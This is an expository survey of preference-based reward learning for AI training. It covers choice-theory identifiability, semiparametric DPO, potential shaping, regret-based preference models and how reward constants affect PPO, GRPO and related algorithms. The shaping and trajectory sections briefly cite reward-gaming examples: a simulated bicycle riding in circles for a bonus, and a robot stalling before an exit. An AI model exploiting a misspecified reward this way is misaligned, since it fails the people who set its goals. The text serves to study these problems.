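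A difference of one percentage point is hard to detect. Suppose we want an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the logistic curve when the normal curve is true, with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting it wrongly. If we already knew the exact shares for A against B and for B against C, we would need about 7,700 votes on A against C. Because we have to estimate those shares too, we need about 16,000 votes on each of the three pairs, or 48,000 in all. We need fewer votes when the gaps between the answers are wider. If A beats B and B beats C 90 per cent of the time, the predictions for A against C are 98.8 per cent (logistic) and 99.5 per cent (normal), and roughly 2,100 votes per pair are enough.

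Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair. A developer can still group pairs that a reward model scores as equally far apart, and check whether the higher-scored answer wins as often as the curve predicts. If it doesn't, either the curve or the reward model could be wrong. No test is possible if each prompt has only two answers and the reward model can assign any gap between them, because every curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent can match any true share of votes at some gap.

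### What choice theory proves without a known curve

Suppose we assume only that the better answer wins more often when the gap in quality is larger, without assuming a particular curve relating the two. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent, then the gap between B and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. But it could be 1.1 times as large or a hundred times as large, because some increasing curve fits each case.

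Comparisons with more answers can narrow this range. Suppose B beats a new answer, D, 70 per cent of the time, as often as A beats B. B's lead over D then equals A's lead over B. If D beats C 60 per cent of the time, D's lead over C is smaller than that. B's lead over C is the sum of these two gaps, so it is between one and two times A's lead over B.

In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu showed when the ruler becomes exact. Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, sets out the theorem. Write P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b, where P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1. Debreu required two conditions:

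- The quadruple condition: P(a, b) is at least P(c, d) exactly when P(a, c) is at least P(b, d).
- Solvability: if a share π lies between P(a, c) and P(a, b), there is some option e for which P(a, e) is exactly π.

If both conditions hold, there are scores u such that P(a, b) is at least P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) is at least u(c) − u(d). Any model based on score differences must satisfy the quadruple condition, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

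Solvability lets us build a scale with equal steps. If option A beats option B 70 per cent of the time, we can find an available option that B beats 70 per cent of the time, then another that this option beats 70 per cent of the time, and so on. We can also find a midpoint M such that A beats M as often as M beats B, and halve the step as often as we like. How often one option beats another that is two steps, or half a step, below it then gives a point on the unknown curve. With unlimited data, this procedure determines the scores and the curve, except for the zero point and the length of the first step.

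Baccelli and Mongin note that the scores are unique in this sense only if we require differences between them to explain the choices. If we replace each score with its exponential, as the Bradley–Terry model does when it uses strengths, ratios explain the same choices equally well.

A finite set of answers cannot supply all the options the procedure needs, so the data leave a range of possible ratios, as with A, B, C and D above. Ryan also notes that without solvability, the quadruple condition no longer guarantees that suitable scores exist, which Dana Scott showed in 1964. Other evidence can partly make up for a small set of answers; *Time will tell* (2018) uses response times to predict exact choice probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared.

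### Choices between lotteries

Another way to measure gaps needs no noise at all. Suppose a user can have a decent answer B for certain, or a lottery that gives an excellent answer A with probability p and a useless answer C otherwise. When p is near 1 the user takes the lottery, and when p is near 0 the user takes B. Let the user be indifferent at p = 0.8. If we set the utility of C to 0 and that of A to 1, the utility of B must be

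0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

so B's lead over C is four times A's lead over B. If we had set C to 10 and A to 60, B would be at 50 and the ratio would still be four. Squaring the utilities to get 1, 0.64 and 0 keeps their order, but the user should then prefer the lottery, which would be worth 0.8 against 0.64 for B. The choices rule that out.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result in the 1940s. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy certain conditions, there is a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries, and it is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The most disputed condition is independence, which requires a preference between two lotteries to stay the same when we mix both with the same third lottery.

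Experimenters have found the method awkward in practice. Baccelli and Mongin describe a 1957 study in which Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel needed an event that their subjects would treat as a fair coin flip. But the subjects cared whether a coin landed heads or tails and whether a die came up odd or even, so the researchers eventually engraved the nonsense syllables ZEJ and ZOJ on the faces of a die. They then offered bets of a few cents and derived utilities from the choices, but could not tell from the data whether the subjects were maximising expected utility.

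Later evidence is mixed. In a 2007 study cited in Ryan's *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice* (2019), Schmidt and Neugebauer gave 24 people the same 28 choices between lotteries on three consecutive days. Most violations of independence came from people who also changed their answers between days, which suggests that noise caused many of the violations. But Ryan also reports that data from Loomes and Sugden firmly reject expected utility combined with noise that depends only on differences. That test cannot show whether the utility theory or the noise model is wrong.

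Baccelli and Mongin also argue, following Luce and Raiffa, that the gaps measured in this way reflect attitudes to risk. A cautious user might insist on p = 0.95 before gambling, which would put B at 0.95 even if the user liked the three answers exactly as much as before. This is an objection to reading the gaps as strength of preference, but it matters less for choosing a policy, because a policy is a lottery over answers and averaging these utilities ranks lotteries as the user would. But annotators in the standard pipeline choose between two fixed answers, so their choices don't provide the information needed to measure these gaps.

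### Training a policy without assuming the curve

A developer who wants a good policy may not need to know the scores. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows how to train a policy on comparisons while leaving the link function unrestricted. The target is the policy π* with the highest expected reward among those whose average divergence from the reference model stays within a fixed budget. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, π*(y | x) is proportional to

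π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive number that depends on the budget. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · h(x, y) + C(x), where h(x, y) = log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Suppose people choose A over B with probability Φ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where Φ is an unknown increasing curve. When we substitute the expression for r, the prompt constant C(x) cancels. The factor β remains, but since Φ is unknown anyway, we can merge the two into a single unknown curve Ψ:

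P(A preferred to B) = Ψ(h(x, A) − h(x, B))

Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two answers affect the choice only through one number, here the difference in h. DPO uses the same index but takes Ψ to be a logistic curve whose scale the developer sets.

Kallus proposes three ways to fit the model. The first searches for the policy and increasing curve that together make the observed choices most probable. The second estimates the curve for each candidate policy by smoothing the observed choices against the index. This objective cannot distinguish an index from its reverse, so Kallus fixes the direction afterwards by checking that a higher index goes with more wins for the second answer. The third doesn't estimate a curve, but looks for a policy under which the pairs where the second answer won have a higher index than the pairs where it lost. In practice,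 Kallus replaces this ranking objective with a smooth approximation that resembles DPO but adds up the margins of two pairs at a time.

Under suitable conditions, all three methods approach the optimal policy as the data grow. The model must be able to represent that policy, the comparisons must cover the answers that the reference model gives, and different prompts must share the same curve. Kallus proves that the first method converges, but not how fast. For one fairly complex class of policies, the second method's error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) and the third's as n^(−1/12), so halving the error would take about 16 times as much data with the second method and about 4,000 times as much with the third.

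The guarantees also require that no other policy in the class fits the choices equally well with a different curve. This normally holds when prompts have at least three possible answers and the comparisons are varied enough, for the same reason that Debreu's ruler works. Suppose a function m converts the true gaps into other gaps that also fit the data. In both sets, the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. If the true gaps from A to B and from B to C are u and v, then m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). An increasing function can satisfy this for all gaps in a range only if it multiplies them by a constant.

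That constant and the prompt constants remain unknown, so the method recovers a policy but not a reward in any particular unit. With a fixed budget, the unit does not affect the policy, because doubling all the rewards also doubles β, the strength of the penalty. If the developer fixed β instead, doubling the rewards would push the policy further from the reference model. The developer still has to choose the budget without help from the comparisons.

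If the noise scale varies between prompts, there is no longer a single curve, and the model cannot learn from the comparisons which prompts should get more of the budget. Kallus also considers noise that varies freely from pair to pair, as long as the better answer still wins more than half the time. The choices then show only which answer in each pair has the higher reward, so any reward function that ranks every pair the same way fits. Kallus concludes that it would generally be impossible to identify anything much more complex than a linear index.

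The experiments simulated choices using a logistic curve that Kallus could distort by replacing it with the average of two logistic curves, one shifted left and the other right. At the largest shift, the better option wins 56 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 94 per cent when the gap is 2. Someone who interpreted those shares using the ordinary logistic curve would conclude that the second gap was more than eleven times the first.

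In a small synthetic problem with ten possible actions and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As the distortion grew, DPO earned less reward, while the smoothing method did best at every level of distortion. Kallus then trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on simulated choices for 5,000 prompts, using another model's scores as the true reward. DPO again did worse as the distortion grew, and the approximate ranking method was the most stable of the three alternatives. Kallus ran this experiment only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively. Because the choices were simulated, the experiment shows that a wrong curve can harm DPO, but not how wrong the logistic curve is for human annotators.

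### When everyone agrees

Leaving the curve unrestricted does not help when the choices are unanimous. Suppose two answers differ only by a spelling mistake, and every annotator picks the correct version. Under Bradley–Terry, a larger lead always fits better, as with any undefeated item, so no finite lead fits best. Another pair differs by a dangerous medical error, which a tenth of the annotators overlook, and the fitted lead is 2.2. The model therefore scores the spelling mistake as far more serious than the medical error.

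If the true share is 100 per cent, the correct version will never lose, so more votes cannot make its lead finite. Yellott points out that the Thurstone models he analyses all imply choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so they cannot represent a choice that people always make.

Azar and colleagues explained in 2023 that no fixed penalty can keep a trained policy near the reference model if the lead grows without limit. When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the penalised objective makes the preferred one e^(lead/τ) times as likely as the other in the trained policy, where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, a lead of 10 makes this ratio about 22,000. Raising τ to 10 reduces it to 2.7, but if training continues until the lead is 100, the ratio is about 22,000 again. Azar and colleagues argued that DPO is more exposed to this problem than RLHF, because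 a separate reward model usually doesn't fit the choices perfectly, which keeps its leads moderate. When a dataset holds a single vote per pair, every pair looks unanimous, including those on which people would split almost evenly.

They proposed replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared error that has a finite target. For each recorded choice, training moves the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities, measured relative to the reference model, towards 1/(2τ) and no further. The penalty still constrains the model, but the developer's choice of τ now determines how strongly the model favours the chosen answer. If every annotator had noticed the medical error, the comparison containing it would have the same target as the one containing the spelling mistake.

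## Which rewards fit comparisons of whole sequences of actions?

So far, each score has belonged to a single answer, but a robot or a game-playing program acts many times before anyone judges it. At every step it is in some state, such as a position on a board, and takes an action that leads to a new state. In reinforcement learning, each step has a reward, and the return of a sequence is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards often counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, for example, a reward keeps 90 per cent of its value if it comes one step later and 81 per cent if two steps later.

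People compare clips of behaviour, as in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, but the learner needs a reward for each step to evaluate sequences nobody has seen. Besides the unknown zero and unit, this adds an ambiguity about how a clip's return is divided among its steps. Even if comparisons fixed the return of a three-step clip at 6, the steps could be worth 2, 2 and 2, or 0, 0 and 6.

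### Moving reward between steps

There is a systematic way to move reward between steps. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and replace the reward for going from s to s′ by action a with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This change is known as potential shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, uses a chain of four states with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. Suppose each step along the chain costs 1 and there is no discounting, so that γ is 1. The shaped rewards add up to

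(−1 + 3 − 0) + (−1 + 6 − 3) + (−1 + 9 − 6) = −3 + 9 − 0 = 6

The 3 and the 6 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. The total changes only by the potential of the last state minus that of the first. An agent can't gain by going back and forth, because a step back loses the 3 that the step forward gained. Bonuses without this property can go wrong. In one example from the slides, a learning agent on a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for approaching its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles.

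A state where the episode ends must have a potential of 0. If the episode ends at the fourth state in the chain, the reward for the last step is −1 + 0 − 6 = −7. The three rewards are then 2, 2 and −7, which add up to −3, the same total as before shaping.

For a sequence that runs to the end of an episode, or for ever with discounting, shaping changes the return from state s by −Φ(s). This amount depends on the agent's current state, not on what it does next, so the best action stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They also proved a converse, that any other kind of bonus added to the steps changes the best policy in some environment.

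### What each kind of comparison can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) gives a general way to decide whether this freedom matters. It puts two reward functions in the same group if both would produce the same data, however much we collect.

The intended use of the reward also sorts reward functions into groups. If we only want the best policy, for instance, all reward functions with the same best policies are interchangeable. Write f(R) for the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) for whatever we want to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

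f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

Skalse and colleagues then worked out the groups for several kinds of comparison. They assumed that people judge a sequence by its return, that every possible pair comes up an unlimited number of times, and that any noise is logistic with a known scale. Comparisons never constrain the reward of a step that cannot occur in the sequences people see. This freedom applies to every row, but the table leaves it out.

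| What people compare | Noise | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of any length | Logistic | Nothing |
| Complete sequences from a starting state | Logistic | Potential shaping, with the same potential at every starting state |
| Fragments of any length | None | The unit; in some environments, any increasing change that keeps zero at zero |
| Complete sequences from a starting state | None | At least the unit and potential shaping with equal starting potentials; the full extent is unknown |
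| Lotteries over complete sequences | None | The unit, and potential shaping with equal starting potentials |

If we know the noise scale, noisy comparisons of fragments identify the reward for every step, because people can compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose return of 0 fixes the zero point. For example, if the noise scale is 1 and people prefer the step 73.1 per cent of the time, its reward is ln(0.731/0.269) = 1. In practice, few annotators would know how to compare a clip with an empty one. If we don't know the noise scale, we can identify the rewards only up to a positive scale factor.

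Complete sequences don't include an empty fragment, so comparing them again leaves the zero point of the returns undetermined. We also can't tell how each return is divided among the steps. In the chain above, rewards of −1, −1 and −1 give the same total as 2, 2 and −7. The starting states must have equal potentials, because otherwise returns from different starting states would shift by different amounts, and comparisons between them would reveal the difference.

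As with single answers, we can learn more about the reward from choices with logistic noise than from perfectly consistent ones, because the error rate depends on the size of the gap in reward between the two sequences. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise lack this property. If people picked the worse sequence 10 per cent of the time whatever the gap, we would learn only how the sequences rank.

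Noiseless comparisons can still reveal the ratio of two rewards when different sequences have equal returns. Suppose one action earns 1 each time and another earns 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice gives a return of 1 + γ, so people are indifferent between that and taking the second action once, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. But if a single step earns a positive reward and every later step earns 0, any positive value for that reward gives the same order.

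When outcomes depend on chance, a ranking of outcomes may not be enough to find the best policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win. The agent should gamble if the win is worth 11, because the gamble then averages 0.5, but not if the win is worth 9, because it then averages −0.5. In both cases, consistent judges rank the win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above the loss.

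With logistic noise, judges would prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Unlimited data would distinguish these rates, but a real dataset is probably too small. Asking people to choose between the safe action and the gamble, before they know the outcome, would show directly which value is right.

Knox and colleagues also simulated gambles in small grid worlds, with 3,000 comparisons per grid. When the gamble could win 100 or lose 1,000, learning from noisy choices gave near-optimal policies in all ten grids, while learning from noiseless choices gave them in none. When it could win 1,000 or lose 50, both failed in all ten. Noise therefore helps only if it is large enough relative to the gaps to show up in the data.

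### When the environment changes

Developers often learn a reward in one environment, such as a simulator, and use it in another. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can fail completely if the data determine only the average reward of each action. Suppose an action in the simulator leads to state A or state B with equal probability and has an average reward of 5. The rewards for reaching A and B could be 0 and 10, 10 and 0, or −95 and 105. If the action leads to A 90 per cent of the time in the real environment, its average reward there is 1, 9 or −75, respectively. Whenever an action's probabilities differ between the two environments, its average reward in the real one could be any number.

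This result applies to demonstrations because an expert chooses actions by their average results. It also requires that the reward can depend on the state a step leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, the two outcomes must have the same reward and the problem does not arise.

Comparisons of sequences avoid this problem if people judge by return, because people see which state each step led to and can compare the outcomes. But these comparisons provide no information about steps that never occur in training. If a simulated robot never drops a glass, no comparison shows how bad that would be, and the reward the model gives it depends on the model's design.

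### Adding the same amount to every step

Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches an exit. If we add 2 to every reward, it receives +1 for each step instead. Without discounting, the return of every n-step clip rises by 2n, so the difference between any two such clips stays the same. Choices between clips of equal length therefore fit both reward functions equally well.

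If the robot can reach the exit in 5 steps or wander for 50, the original rewards give returns of −5 and −50, and the new rewards give 5 and 50. A robot trained on the new rewards will therefore put off finishing for as long as it can.

The constant is harmless if all sequences from a given state have the same length, because it then raises all their returns equally. It is also harmless in an endless task with no exit. With discounting, this follows from potential shaping. Let γ be 0.9 and give every state a potential of −20. Each step then gains

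0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2

so adding 2 to every step is a case of potential shaping and cannot change the best policy. An exit breaks this equivalence, because its potential must be 0. Shaping would add 0 + 20 = 20 to the step that reaches the exit, which is exactly what an extra 2 per step for ever is worth. The plain constant adds only 2 to that step, so a robot that leaves gives up the other 18.

Comparing clips of unequal length can reveal the constant. Suppose one clip reaches the exit in one step and another in three. If the reward is −1 per step, the returns are −1 and −3, and the logistic formula predicts that 88 per cent of choices will favour the shorter clip. If the reward is +1 per step, the formula predicts that only 12 per cent will.

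Knox and colleagues use this idea by including clips in which the episode ends early and setting all rewards after the end to 0. This fixes the constant, but it assumes that the judges also give no value to the time after the end. If finishing early would free the robot for other useful work, they may give that time some value, and the learned constant will then be wrong.

Other researchers have removed the ambiguity by centring the rewards on zero, penalising large rewards or making every episode equally long. Christiano and colleagues centred the rewards and used episodes of equal length. Knox and colleagues object that papers using such methods don't discuss what the methods imply about the behaviour people want.

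### Do people judge clips by their return?

The results so far assume that people prefer the clip with the higher return, apart from noise. Knox and colleagues call this quantity the partial return, because it counts only the rewards within the clip, and they doubt that people judge this way. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and two clips start five steps from a goal. The agent moves two steps closer in one and two steps further away in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the model predicts an even split, although most people would surely prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

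They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fall short of the best ones. Write V*(s) for the highest return available from state s. If nothing depends on chance, the regret of a clip is

V*(first state) − (rewards in the clip + V*(last state))

The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the agent that approaches the goal and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the other agent. If we use minus the regret as the score in the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer the approaching agent 98 per cent of the time. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues use the expected result of each action instead of the actual one, so an agent that buys a lottery ticket and wins still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

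They prove that choices based on regret identify the best policies, with or without noise, if people compare all pairs of clips of a given length often enough. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. No other clip is chosen over a zero-regret clip more than half the time, so the choices identify the zero-regret clips, which show the optimal actions in each state. Any reward function that fits all the choices must therefore have the same best policies.

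Partial return has no such guarantee. Without noise, comparisons based on it can fail to determine whether a gamble is worth taking. Even with logistic noise, comparisons of equal-length clips can't identify a constant added to the reward at every step, which matters if episodes can end at different times. Comparisons of single-step clips also can't identify the discount factor, because discounting affects only later steps.

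The guarantee for regret applies to policies in the environment where people made the choices, not to the rewards themselves. Potential shaping never changes regret, so choices based on regret cannot identify it. Regret also depends only on the expected result of each action, so the theorem by Skalse and colleagues applies, and a reward learned this way may fail in an environment with different transition probabilities.

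### The delivery experiment

To find out how people choose, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes a delivery on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the game. Each move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers discarded the data of 58 people who scored poorly on a test of the rules, and of 35 more who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

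The regret model predicted these choices slightly better. Its average loss on held-out data was 0.57, against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 56, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people actually made.

Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the value of the first state, the rewards in the clip and the value of the last state. The regret model sets these weights to −1, 1 and 1, and partial return sets them to 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People evidently considered where the van ended up, but gave where it started only about half the weight that the regret model does.

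The differences were larger when the researchers used the choices to learn rewards and then computed the best policy for those rewards. On a scale where moving at random scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 1, the regret model scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7 with the first 1,437 choices. The researchers then collected a second batch of choices to help the partial-return model, including clips that ended early. With all the data, both models came close to optimal. When the researchers removed only the pairs with early endings, partial return fell back to −12.7, so the missing per-step constant is the likely cause of its low scores.

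With training sets of about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. But the task was a small grid with only six reward features, and the participants had learned the true rewards in dollars. The regret model is also harder to use, because computing regret requires estimating the best possible behaviour under each reward function the learner tries.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

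The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. If they can't, a learner may infer the wrong reward, as *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the true layout, and assumes that the person does too, will infer that the left edge carries a large reward.

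Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the rewards in the clip plus V(last state), where V is the person's own estimate of the future return, right or wrong. The learner fits the rewards and V together, so the mistaken belief about the left edge changes V but not the rewards. If people judge by partial return, the method still recovers suitable rewards, because V can be zero everywhere.

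They prove that, under two axioms, any rewards and V that explain all of a person's preferences between clips also yield rewards that rank whole futures as the person would. One axiom requires the person to imagine a future in which the effects of a clip eventually wear off, so it doesn't fit a task with several permanent outcomes, such as a delivery that ends either at the destination or in a collision.

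Knox and colleagues had already tested a similar model on their delivery data. It used the actual highest return available from the last state instead of the person's estimate. The regret model did at least as well as this model at every training-set size. But the participants had practised the game and passed a test on its rules, so the experiment is weak evidence about judges with mistaken beliefs.

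A more recent proposal, *SP3O* (2026), lies between partial return and regret. It assumes people can work out from a clip how the policy they are watching would continue, but it doesn't assume they know the best possible continuation.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the partial return and regret models predict the same choices if the two clips start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if we treat each word as an action, since the next state is the text so far with the new word added. The choice between the models therefore matters mainly when people judge fragments, such as a few seconds of a robot's movement or an agent's unfinished task.

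## Does the missing constant change what a trained model does?

A reward model fitted to comparisons adds an arbitrary constant to the rewards for each prompt, because annotators compare answers only within a prompt. This constant has no effect on the finished language model in the ideal problem that RLHF tries to solve, but it does affect the results of some practical algorithms. DPO has no separate reward model, but it has a related gap that can make a model less likely to give the answers people preferred.

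### The best policy under a penalty

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model. For a single prompt, write q(y) for the reference model's probability of answer y, p(y) for the trained policy's probability, r(y) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty, which the first section called τ. The quantity to maximise is

Σ p(y) · r(y) − β · Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / q(y))

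To find the best p, give each answer a weight of q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) and let Z be the sum of all the weights. Dividing each weight by Z produces a set of probabilities:

p*(y) = q(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β · ln(p*(y) / q(y)) + β · ln Z. If we put this in place of r(y) above, the quantity to maximise becomes

β · ln Z − β · Σ p(y) · ln(p(y) / p*(y))

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*. The best policy is therefore p*.

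Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies each weight and Z by e^(c/β), so p* stays the same. This holds for each prompt separately, so the constant can differ between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues state this result in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), where they call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. The weights are 3.69, 0.82 and 0.20, which add up to 4.71. The table shows the best policy for these rewards, for the same rewards with 100 added to each, and for the original rewards doubled.

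| Answer | Reference model | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | Rewards 102, 101, 100 | Rewards 4, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.919 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.173 | 0.173 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.007 |

Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, because the formula contains only the ratio r/β. A developer who copies β from a project with a different reward model may therefore get a policy that departs much more or much less from the reference model than expected.

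The constant cancels only because the policy does not influence the prompt. In a conversation it does, because each reply affects what the user writes next. Suppose the reward model scores every turn and training adds up the scores. If one reply tends to lead to a follow-up question with a constant of 5, and another to one with a constant of 0, the policy will favour the first reply for a reason that no annotator's choice supports. The robot that put off reaching the exit had the same problem.

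### Learning from sampled answers

A language model has too many possible answers for a developer to compute all the weights. Instead, the policy produces some answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the policy's parameters. The simplest method, REINFORCE, pushes each sampled answer's log-probability up or down in proportion to its reward.

Adding a constant to the reward still doesn't change the training update averaged over all possible samples. Probabilities add up to one, so any changes in them add up to zero, and multiplying every change by the same constant keeps the total at zero. But training uses a limited number of samples, and the constant changes what each one contributes to the update.

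Suppose a policy initially chooses answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It has one adjustable number, or logit, per answer, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, drawing C causes no change. If they are 102, 101 and 100, drawing C gives a strong push towards C, although it is the worst answer. The average push on A's logit is 0.35 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.67 in the first and 50.7 in the second. The second case therefore needs about 5,700 times as many samples to average out the noise equally well.

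The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the rewards. Subtracting 1.3, which is the policy's average reward with the first set, leaves the average push on A at 0.35 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.17. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step for language models, where REINFORCE normalises the rewards over a batch of samples to reduce this noise. Sampled answers with below-average rewards then lose probability.

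### Why PPO reacts to a shift

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was for years the default algorithm for the last stage of RLHF. It trains a second network to predict the reward the policy will earn on a prompt, and uses that prediction, V(x), as the baseline. An answer's advantage is its reward minus V(x). PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It stops adjusting an answer once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent.

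Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, ask whether an algorithm makes identical updates when we replace a reward function with an equivalent one and keep the prompts and sampled answers the same. They prove that DPO does and PPO does not. For PPO, consider an answer of a single token (a word or part of a word). If we add δ(x) to the reward, the advantage becomes

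r(x, y) + δ(x) − V(x)

Adding δ(x) to the reward for every answer to prompt x leaves the advantage unchanged only if the value estimate V(x) also rises by δ(x), but V starts from the same values whichever reward function we use. In longer answers, the reward arrives with the last token and PPO passes part of it back to earlier ones. The shift shrinks by a constant factor with each token back from the end, so the arbitrary constant affects later tokens more. With a factor of 0.95, a token 20 places before the end receives 36 per cent of the shift.

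A large positive shift can also remove the differences between answers. If every sampled answer has a positive advantage, PPO pushes the probabilities of good and bad answers towards the same limit of a 20 per cent increase.

The problem shrinks as V learns. Suppose the constant is 100 for every prompt, V starts at 0, and each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After 50 updates, V is off by about 0.5. Constants that vary between prompts are harder to learn because V must predict them from the prompt's text. It can do so if they follow a pattern, such as higher scores for coding questions, but it can't learn an irregular constant for a prompt that appears only once in training. The theorem concerns single updates and doesn't imply that PPO ends up with a different policy after long training.

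Wu and colleagues' alternative, P3O, draws two answers per prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so the constant cancels exactly. They trained models of one and six billion parameters to answer questions, and GPT-4 rated P3O's answers better than PPO's 57.0 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about the constant, because P3O also treats a whole answer as one action, while PPO works token by token, and the experiment did not vary the constant.

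### From re-centred rewards to GRPO

Developers of early RLHF systems re-centred the rewards to deal with the constant, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts, shifted the reward model's scores so that human-written reference summaries scored zero on average. Ouyang and colleagues did the same for InstructGPT in 2022, using answers their annotators had written.

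These corrections remove only one overall constant, so PPO's baseline has to learn the differences between prompts.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the constant for each prompt without a second network. The policy produces a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

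Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Adding 100 to all three rewards raises the mean by 100 too, so the advantages don't change. Multiplying the rewards by 5 multiplies both their distances from the mean and the standard deviation by 5, which also leaves the advantages unchanged. Subtracting the mean removes the prompt constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale between prompts.

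Several later methods keep the subtraction and change the division. The table compares them on two prompts with three answers each. The rewards are 2, 1 and 0 for the first prompt and 110, 105 and 100 for the second, which has a large constant and a larger scale.

| Method | Advantages, first prompt | Advantages, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean of all six rewards | −51, −52, −53 | 57, 52, 47 |
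| GRPO | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
| Dr. GRPO: subtract the group mean only | 1, 0, −1 | 5, 0, −5 |
| RLOO: subtract the mean of the other answers in the group | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 7.5, 0, −7.5 |
| REINFORCE++ with a group baseline: subtract the group mean, divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch | 0.34, 0, −0.34 | 1.70, 0, −1.70 |

Subtracting only the overall mean lowers the probability of every answer sampled for the first prompt and raises the probability of every answer sampled for the second, even the worst. All the other methods avoid this. Two more variants from 2025, DAPO and GSPO, change other parts of the algorithm but keep GRPO's formula for the advantage.

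Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0 also become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a trivial difference in quality counts as much in training as a serious one, which matters if the original sizes meant something. Developers often use GRPO on problems with checkable answers, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one, and 1 if four are correct. Dr. GRPO drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to questions that are very hard or very easy for the model.

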